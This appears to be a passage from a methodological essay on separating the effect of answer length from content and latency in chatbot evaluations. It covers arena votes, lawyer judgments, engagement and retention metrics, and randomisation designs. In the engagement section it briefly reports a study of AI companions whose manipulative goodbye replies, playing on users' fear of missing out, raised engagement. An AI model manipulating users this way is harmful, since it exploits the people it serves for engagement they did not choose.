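Arena's voters tend to choose longer answers, and Li and colleagues found that length was the dominant style factor in those votes. If people reward length for its own sake, removing the whole effect of length from a score should make it agree less well with their raw votes. A rise in agreement is therefore not evidence that the adjustment isolates the effect of length. It could mean that the AI judge had favoured length more than people did and that the adjustment brought its scores closer to their preferences.

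The choice of models also matters. Proprietary models often wrote shorter answers than open ones and generally rose after the adjustment. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 gained 20 places, and the open model Guanaco 13B lost 12. If Arena's voters preferred the proprietary models for reasons unrelated to length, adding points to every proprietary model might also have raised the correlation. Even dividing each win rate by a function of the average length difference, without a causal model, raised the correlation to 0.96.

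Testing the causal claim would require changing the lengths. Researchers could rewrite a sample of answers to match the baseline's length without changing their content, have the judge compare them with the baseline's answers again, and check whether the new win rates match the predicted ones.

### How leaderboards adjust for length now

Most arenas use some version of this regression. Arena, formerly LMArena, has shown its style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The ranking adjusts for token count, headers, lists and bold type. Its code, *Arena-Rank*, is open source, so anyone can rerun the rankings with different style terms.

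In August 2025 Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default for models that search the web, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added corrections for two other biases, one toward the answer on the left and one toward models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Those corrections are safer than the one for length, because both features are fixed before either model starts to write and so can't reflect the quality of the answer.

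In the votes analyzed in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Scale AI suggests that a bias towards long answers partly drove the two models' scores. But the models would also have dropped if their answers were long because they contained more, and Scale AI acknowledges that unobserved confounders could explain the associations with style.

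MedArena, where clinicians compare models, adds a term for whether an answer contains citations (*MedArena*, 2026). Clinicians may have good reason to prefer answers with sources, so this term could remove some of the quality that the ranking is meant to capture. Automatic benchmarks have also adopted this approach. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) describes how Arena-Hard-v2 keeps the AI judge's verdicts unchanged and adds relative length to the regression that combines them.

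In a recent study by Huang and colleagues, adjusting for length and formatting nearly eliminated one model's lead. Ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same base model, and people compared the results blind with NVIDIA's own version. NVIDIA's model scored 1,182 points and the best of the ten scored 1,161, a gap that corresponds to NVIDIA's model winning about 53% of votes between the two. After the adjustment, the scores were 1,095 and 1,094. The lead may have come from style, or the adjustment may have removed some real superiority. The coefficient on length was also uncertain. It was 0.17 (interval −0.04 to 0.37) in this first round, which had 795 votes, and 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) in a second round with 1,096 votes, after the agents had used the feedback to retrain their models.

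In the second round, one model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled score went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's model to 35 points below. The longer answers were presumably more complete, which would be a real improvement. But a single coefficient may also fit such a large change in length poorly, so the adjusted score could still include some of the reward for length.

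Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing raw and adjusted rankings side by side as a sensitivity analysis. On the French arena they studied, the model gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places when they adjusted for formatting and 48 when they also adjusted for length and language. A reader who sees only one of these rankings can't tell how much a model's position depends on which features were adjusted for.

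### Setting the length by hand

In *JudgmentBench*, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents under instructions for excellent, good or intermediate work, and the better instructions nearly always produced the longer document. The instruction is the cause and length is the mediator. The length experiment then gave documents written under the weaker instruction a length that the instruction would not have produced by itself, so it did not rely on natural variation in length.

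Twelve of the lawyers who had judged the original documents returned for 300 further judgments. The researchers left the excellent document unchanged and regenerated the weaker one with the same model and settings, plus a request for a certain length. If the excellent document had w_E words and the weaker one w_B, the target was

T = 2w_E − w_B

If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the other had 700, the target would be 1,300, so the gap would stay at 300 words but change direction. The researchers accepted the first complete document that was within 5% of the target and longer than the excellent one.

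The decomposition described earlier splits the excellent document's original advantage into a part L, which changes sign when the gap reverses, and a remainder Q, which does not. L is therefore half the fall in the win rate, (before − after) / 2. The size of both parts depends on how good the weaker document was meant to be:

| Excellent document against | Judgments | Before | After | L | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
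| Intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% | 15.8 points | 8.6 points |
| Good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| Both | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% | 13.3 | 7.0 |

The decomposition predicts that the excellent document would win 57.0% of the time if the two documents were the same length. The 7 percentage points above 50% are its estimate of the controlled direct effect.

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for Q is 0.7 to 13.2 points, and length's share of the advantage could be from about 44% to 94%. The intervals come from resampling the 12 lawyers and don't account for similarities between judgments on the same task, so the real uncertainty may be greater.

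The decomposition also assumes that being longer helps the excellent document as much as being shorter hurts it, and that regeneration changes nothing else that matters to the lawyers. The second assumption is doubtful, since a model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 will probably add some analysis. If the added material improved the weaker document enough to cost the excellent one d points, then

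L = (before − after − d) / 2

With d = 10, L falls to about 8 points, and length's share of the original advantage falls from 66% to 41%. If stretching the document to its target made it worse, d is negative and L is larger than 13.3. The researchers caution that the decomposition does not separate length bias from substantive quality.

A control group of unchanged pairs would have helped. The paper does not mention any pairs that the lawyers judged again in their original form. Random inconsistency alone would not lower the average win rate, but the lawyers may have worked faster or less attentively when they returned. If the excellent document would have won only 60% of unchanged pairs the second time, the reversal would account for a fall of 16.3 points instead of 26.7. L would then be about 8 points of a 10-point advantage, which is a smaller effect in absolute terms but a larger share.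 Inattention alone could not push the win rate below 50%, although sampling error might have.

### Randomising both the model and the length

No published study appears to randomise both the model and the length of its answers and then collect people's votes. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* comes closest. It tested versions of one model from several training stages at the same four length targets and measured whether the answers included certain disclosures. One stage had made answers about ten times shorter and disclosures rarer. The researchers first adjusted for the length of each answer, but abandoned this because training had changed the length. They compared the versions at each assigned target instead.

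For that stage, assigning shorter lengths reproduced most of the drop in disclosures. The researchers point out that shorter answers are therefore enough to produce most of the drop, but that this does not prove training produced it that way. The result is clearer for another stage, which increased disclosures. The trained model disclosed more often than the base model at every target, by 60 to 82 percentage points. At the target of 800 characters, its median answer had 620 characters and the base model's had 1,062, so longer answers can't explain its higher disclosure rate at that target.

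These results also show that two models given the same length target may write very different amounts. For votes, it would be better to let each model answer normally and then have an editor or a rewriting model adjust the length. The developer would prepare two versions of each model's answer, one at its original length and one at the length of the other model's answer to the same prompt. All four versions should go through the same number of rewrites, so that none benefits from extra polish. Each reader would then see one of the four at random.

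In the constructed example, this experiment would provide every approval rate in the table, including the 52% and the 60% that logs never contain. It estimates the natural effects without the usual assumption about content, as long as the rewriting keeps the content intact. Comparing the table's two rows would also show whether length raises approval more for one model than for the other.

The small effect of length determines how many votes the experiment needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point effect at the 5% level, it needs about 4,800 independent votes in each of the four cells, or 19,000 in all. Detecting the 10-point effect of content would take only about 200 per cell. In the variant of the example where length adds 4 points for the new model and nothing for the old one, 4,800 votes per cell would also be enough to detect the difference between the models. A 2-point difference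 would require four times as many.

A design that needs fewer votes assigns each answer to one of two widely separated lengths, such as 200 and 400 words. This doubles the effect in the example, so a quarter as many votes are enough. The design estimates the controlled direct effect at those two lengths, not the natural effects. In either design, some answers cannot be condensed far enough without losing content. The developer can exclude prompts on which any of the four versions fails a content check, but the estimates then apply only to the remaining prompts.

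## Estimating effects on engagement

If a developer runs the padding experiment in a live product and records what users do instead of whether they approve, random assignment still makes the two groups comparable. But the outcome is harder to interpret, because users may read longer, ask another question or leave for reasons that have little to do with how much they value the answer.

### Reading time

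At 240 words a minute, reading a 200-word answer takes 50 seconds. Padding the answer to 400 words adds another 50 seconds for anyone who finishes it, even if the extra words don't interest them. If 60% of users read all the extra words and the rest read none, average reading time rises by 30 seconds.

*Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of AI systems that ask clarifying questions, treats the time people spend reviewing an answer as engagement. Without clarifying questions, participants spent 80.7 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60.4. If reading times vary that much, an experiment needs only about 23 readings per group for an 80% chance of detecting 50 extra seconds. Detecting the 4-point gain in approval takes about 2,430 votes per group. A test of padding would therefore need far less data to show a clear rise in reading time than to show whether people liked the padding.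 *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compares chat models on average time spent per visiting user, which has the same weakness as a measure of engagement.

Dividing the time by the word count creates the opposite error. A user who reads the first 200 words of either version and then stops averages 0.25 seconds per word on the short answer and 0.125 on the long one, despite reading the same amount. Fixed time limits can also bias results against long answers. Meta's models predicted whether a user would continue within ten minutes, and someone with more to read has less of that time left to reply.

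### Follow-up questions and departures

A follow-up question may come from interest or from confusion. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), where participants reported on their own conversations with language models, 61.5% of conversations included a follow-up. Participants said that 30.0% of those conversations had failed, compared with 12.0% of conversations that ended after one exchange. A rise in follow-ups after longer answers could therefore be a bad sign, although the gap doesn't show that any particular follow-up was one, because hard tasks probably cause both follow-ups and failures. Padding might hide the point and force users to ask again, while a thorough answer might reduce follow-ups by answering the next question in advance.

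Long conversations aren't a reliable sign of benefit either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation was on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot sent a message expressing romantic interest. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested manipulative replies to users saying goodbye. Replies that played on the fear of missing out increased engagement most, and curiosity consistently mediated the effects.

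Users may leave because the answer worked. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) studied a search engine that answers some questions directly on the results page. Trained judges watched recordings of search sessions and decided whether the users had found what they wanted. Of 1,895 searches that ended without a click, the judges rated 53.2% as successful. They rated 6.5% of the 5,009 searches with a click as unsuccessful. The sample had a larger share of difficult sessions than ordinary traffic, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic, but counting every departure as a failure would still be wrong.

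Hwang and colleagues then trained models to predict the judges' verdicts from behaviour such as scrolling, time on the page and rewording of the search. For searches without a click, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures) was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The researchers also examined 12 experiments that had significantly changed sessions per user. The predicted success rate moved in the same direction as sessions per user in seven, did not change significantly in four, and moved in the opposite direction in one.

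This kind of success measure can be biased in a test of length, because longer answers take more time and scrolling to read. The models count limited scrolling as a sign of success, so they might misclassify satisfied users who scrolled to the end of a long answer. Suppose 60% of users succeed in each group, and the model labels 30% of failures as successes in both. If it correctly labels 70% of successes after short answers but only 60% after long ones, the measured success rates are 54% and 48%. This 6-point difference comes entirely from measurement error. Hwang and colleagues warn that changes to an interface can alter these signals mechanically. A developer can guard against this by having judges label sessions from both groups and checking that the model's error rates are the same in each.

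What a user writes next is more informative than whether they write again. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* examined 1,718 cases in which a confused student received a reply from an AI tutor and then wrote again. The replies averaged 442 words. Students showed understanding after 16.2% of the shortest quarter of replies and 6.1% of the longest quarter. They showed renewed confusion after 20.8% of the shortest quarter and 30.1% of the longest.

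The researchers do not call this an effect of length, because reply lengths were not randomly assigned and more confused students may have received longer replies. They controlled for concrete elaboration and encouraging language, but not for how confused the students were. Their measure of understanding is also indirect. It includes moving to a new topic without expressing confusion, so a student who gave up could be counted as having understood.

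The analysis also had to leave out 194 of the 1,912 confused messages because the student wrote nothing more after the tutor's reply. If long replies caused more students to leave, the students who remained after long replies would differ from those who remained after short ones.

### Measuring only the users who stay

The same problem can arise in a properly randomised experiment. For example, a developer might randomly give users short or long answers and count how many turns they take afterwards.

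| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users who continue | 50% | 40% |
| Further turns per continuing user | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Further turns per user assigned | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Long answers seem to increase engagement by 12.5% among users who continue, but they reduce it by 10% among all users. Both figures are correct, though only the second compares the groups the developer randomised.

The average number of turns among users who remain can rise even if long answers encourage no one to stay longer. Suppose long answers drove away a tenth of all users, who would otherwise have taken 2 turns each, and had no effect on the rest. Total turns per user would fall by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, from 2.0 to 1.8. The average among those who remained would rise from 4.0 to 4.5, only because the users who left would have taken fewer turns than average.

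Bounds published by the economist David Lee in 2009 can help the developer estimate the effect on people who would continue after either kind of answer. Here they rely on the assumption that long answers drive some users away but never keep a user who would have left after a short one. Suppose the users who continue after short answers split evenly into five groups, taking 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 turns. Long answers drive away a fifth of these users, but the developer can't tell which fifth. The rest average 4.5 turns after long answers. If the 2-turn group left, the remaining users would also have averaged 4.5 turns with short answers, so the effect on them is zero. If the 6-turn group left, the remaining users would have averaged 3.5 turns with short answers, so long answers added one turn. The effect is therefore between 0 and 1 turn.

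Meta's two engagement measures differ in the same way as the last two rows of the table. Nie and colleagues define breadth as the average share of days on which a user engaged, counting every user in the group. Depth divides the total amount of engagement by the number of users who engaged at all:

depth = total engagement / number of users with any engagement

A model that drives away casual users can therefore raise depth. This probably doesn't explain Meta's largest gains, because breadth rose too. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%, though the reward model trained on user traffic had scored it higher in 70.7% of comparisons. Total engagement per assigned user would be a useful third measure, since its denominator includes everyone assigned to the model.

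None of Meta's reported tests varied length alone. The average reply stayed at roughly 50 to 65 tokens across 15 versions, so the company increased engagement without making replies much longer. Nie and colleagues found that models trained to predict thumbs-up reactions favoured wordy answers over clarifying questions. They explain that users often don't react to an early question but give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The timing of the feedback could make users appear to prefer longer replies.

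Some experiments have selected users after assigning the treatment. *The Wizard of Curiosities* (2023) tested whether fun facts improved conversations with an Alexa assistant, and kept only conversations of at least three turns. Users who accepted a fact gave an average rating of 3.94, compared with 3.55 for those who were offered facts but accepted none and 3.62 for the group without facts. Comparing 3.94 with 3.62 would confuse the effect of the facts with the goodwill of users who chose to hear them. It is fairer to compare 3.62 with 3.83, the average for the whole group with facts. But facts could have helped some conversations reach three turns, so even this comparison may be biased.

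*Alquist 2.0* (2020) compares a longer opening chat of eight topics with one of three. The two versions had nearly identical results, but the analysis included only conversations that users rated, 906 with the short opening and 883 with the long one. Because these counts are similar, the longer opening probably did not change how many people gave ratings, but it may have changed which kinds of people did.

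### Randomising users instead of messages

A developer could randomise answer length by message, by conversation, or by user. Randomising by message provides the most data and works well for immediate reactions such as a thumbs-up, but poorly for outcomes that build up over many answers. If a user who has seen ten short and ten long answers comes back the next day, the developer can't tell whether the short or the long answers brought them back.

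Earlier answers can also affect whether a user replies to the current one. Suppose a long answer lowers the chance of another message by 1 point, and a history of long answers lowers it by 2 more. If the length of each answer is randomized separately, users who receive a long answer have the same average history as those who receive a short one. Comparing the two groups therefore shows a drop of 1 point, but making every answer long would lower the chance by 3.

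The model itself can carry length over from one turn to the next. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the text their reward model scored, but the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply during training. They attribute this to the model's tendency to copy the style of earlier turns. If models also copy length, a first answer randomly assigned to be long will make later answers longer, so those assigned to be short will be longer than intended.

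Randomising users avoids these problems because each person gets one policy throughout. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, did this on Chai, an app for chatting with AI characters. They put at least 10,000 new users in each group, kept each group on one chatbot system and tracked retention for thirty days. To screen systems more quickly, they used the average number of user messages per conversation. Their approach raised messages per conversation by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%.

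Estimating effects on retention requires a much larger sample. Detecting a rise in retention from 30% to 31%, with 80% power at the 5% level, takes about 33,000 users per group. Recording more messages from each user doesn't reduce that number, because each user still provides only one retention outcome. For outcomes measured after every message, the standard errors should still be clustered by user.

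The length of the test also matters because habits take time to change. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, reports that changes to the ranking of social media content can take about a month to reach half of their long-term effect on daily use. If the effect of answer length approached its long-term size exponentially at the same rate, only 15% of it would be visible at the end of a seven-day test. Most of the practitioners behind the paper's lessons also agreed that novelty often changes the size of an effect after the first few days. New users have no habits to unlearn, so a developer may want to analyse them separately.

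Short-term and long-term effects sometimes have opposite signs. In an experiment in the same paper, Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. Users put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually came back less often. Researchers running a short test could have mistaken that effort for engagement, just as they could mistake extra reading or repeated questions for interest when testing padded answers.

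Giving short and long answers to separate groups of users is safer than switching each user from short to long halfway through. Switching would cancel stable differences between people, but effects can outlast the treatment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which some users were eligible to see a reminder video for one week. The relative effect on an engagement measure was 15.6% that week and still between 5% and 8% in each of the next seven weeks. With similar carry-over, users' behaviour in the second half of a switching experiment would partly reflect the first half.

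### Length and retention in role-playing chats

No published experiment appears to have randomised only the length of chatbot answers and then measured follow-up questions or retention. The closest study is *Unveiling the Secrets of Engaging Conversations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which used 53 pairs of role-playing models from A/B tests, each with at least 140 new users per model per day. In every pair, one model had retained more users on at least six of seven days. The study compared the two models' conversations on nine features.

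Length had the strongest link with retention. Models with better retention tended to write longer turns, some averaging over 100 words, while the average across all characters was 62 words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that longer turns let the model act as a storyteller, but caution that their results are correlations.

The tests compared whole models, so length was not the only difference. The models that retained more users also described actions and surroundings more often, which adds content as well as length. Retention could also increase measured length, because the measure averages over all turns and so gives long conversations more weight. If replies grow longer as a story develops, a model that keeps users will appear wordier. The study is a good reason to test longer replies in role-playing, where users want a story, but it does not estimate the effect of lengthening them. The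 result may not apply to users who want a quick fact.

### Stored answers that appear at once

Longer answers also take longer to arrive. In WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations, *Worth the Wait?* found that replies twice as long had waits about 53% longer. The paper uses three natural sources of variation to separate the effect of an answer's delivery from the effect of its content.

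The cleanest evidence comes from compar:IA, the French government's arena. In March 2026, the site began storing answers to opening prompts to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that the same model had recently answered, the site randomly either replayed a stored answer or had the model write a new one. New answers streamed onto the screen as the model wrote them, taking a median of 4.3 seconds. The site was meant to replay stored answers at a similar pace, but its software cut the pauses short, and the median replay took 0.3 seconds.

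Replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval about 17 to 34). This estimate comes from 1,005 votes and compares answers to the same prompt. The earlier comparison of identical text covered 265 stored texts, with win rates of 57% when streamed and 29% when replayed. When the same text was replayed rather than streamed, voters were 23 points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The reasons people give for a vote can therefore be poor evidence about the text.

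The lottery appears to have assigned replays at random. For the same model and prompt, replays were unrelated to the visitor's experience or the time of day, and they were only 1.3% longer than new answers. Replays might have changed who voted, so the researchers calculated Lee bounds for conversations in which exactly one answer was eligible for the draw. The estimated loss was still between 28.9 and 39.6 points.

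Part of the penalty came from the contrast with a streaming answer beside the replay. A replay's thumbs-up rate was 3.0 percentage points lower next to a new answer and 1.4 points lower next to another replay, when both appeared all at once, compared with a usual rate of 5.6%. The lottery covered only repeated prompts, many of them short, and a single prompt accounted for 19% of eligible answers, so the size of the penalty may differ for longer or more personal questions.

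Replays had no detectable effect on follow-up questions, whose rate rose by an estimated 0.8 percentage points from a base of 8.8% (interval −0.3 to 1.9). Delivery can greatly change a preference signal without visibly changing this engagement signal.

### Congestion and follow-up questions

To study slower streaming, *Worth the Wait?* uses congestion as an instrument, a source of delay outside the visitor's control. The researchers calculated how slow each answer was for its model, month and length, then averaged the slowness of the same model's answers to other visitors on the same day. This average strongly predicted the delay a given visitor experienced, with a first-stage F-statistic of 1,066. The method for WildChat was similar but compared models used within the same hour.

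The table converts the instrumental-variable estimates into the effect of doubling the wait. The WildChat figure is approximate because its analysis uses a slightly different scale.

| Outcome | Usual rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Slower answer wins the vote on compar:IA | 50% | −2.0 (−5.4 to 1.4) |
| Visitor asks a second question on compar:IA | 23.1% | −1.4 (−2.7 to 0.0) |
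| User sends another message in WildChat | 39.2% | −1.2 (−2.2 to −0.3) |

Waiting seems to make people less likely to continue. Its effect on votes is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but votes wouldn't measure the full effect of waiting anyway, because a delay that slows both answers equally gives neither an advantage. The estimate for returning to compar:IA within a week was also slightly negative, but not distinguishable from zero.

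The instrument passed most of its balance checks. On congested days, compar:IA visitors were no more experienced, their prompts were no longer, and the answers were about the same length. But the answers contained about 6% less visible reasoning text for each doubling of the congestion measure. If congestion made the models reason less and answer worse, some of the lost follow-ups would be due to the content of the answers. When reasoning models were excluded, the estimated loss was somewhat smaller and no longer clearly different from zero. In WildChat, message and reply lengths were balanced within each hour, but a slightly smaller share of users were in the United States when a model was congested.

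The ordinary regressions, which use all differences in speed, give similar average losses with much less uncertainty. They also suggest that the loss doesn't grow evenly with waiting time. On compar:IA, almost all of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where waits were typically around a minute or more. In WildChat, where the median reply took six seconds, most of it came from moving out of the fastest tenth, so even a few extra seconds may do harm on some services.

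### Length experiments in which delivery time varies

These estimates show how delay could hide an effect of length. If doubling the length makes the wait 53% longer, the WildChat estimate implies that the delay alone lowers continuation by about 0.8 points. If the extra words themselves raised continuation by 1 point, the net effect would be an increase of only about 0.2 points.

| | 10-second wait | 15-second wait |
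|---|---|---|
| 200 words | 40.0% | 39.2% |
| 400 words | 41.0% | 40.2% |

An ordinary test compares 200-word responses shown after 10 seconds with 400-word responses shown after 15, and finds a gain of only 0.2 points. This figure combines the effects of length and waiting time, so it would mislead a developer who expects faster hardware to remove the delay. Randomising length and waiting time separately tests all four combinations and gives an estimate of each effect. Detecting the 1-point effect of length would take about 38,000 users at each length, half of them at each waiting time.

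When answers are streamed, no design can hold every aspect of delivery constant. At 20 words per second, a 200-word answer finishes in 10 seconds and a 400-word answer in 20. Streaming the short answer at 10 words per second makes them finish together but changes the pace, and pace can itself matter. *Worth the Wait?* cites an experiment in which readers gave the same text its highest quality ratings when it appeared slightly faster than they could read. One workable option is to give both versions the same starting delay and pace, and count the longer answer's later finish as part of the effect of length. Another is to randomise pace as well as length.

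Showing both versions in full after the same delay removes the difference in waiting but may still distort the result. The penalty for replayed answers was 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters, 34 points for medium lengths and 48 points above 1,500 characters. The trend is uncertain, and a test that treated length as continuous did not confirm it. If the trend is real, an experiment that shows answers all at once will underestimate how well long answers do in a product that streams them.
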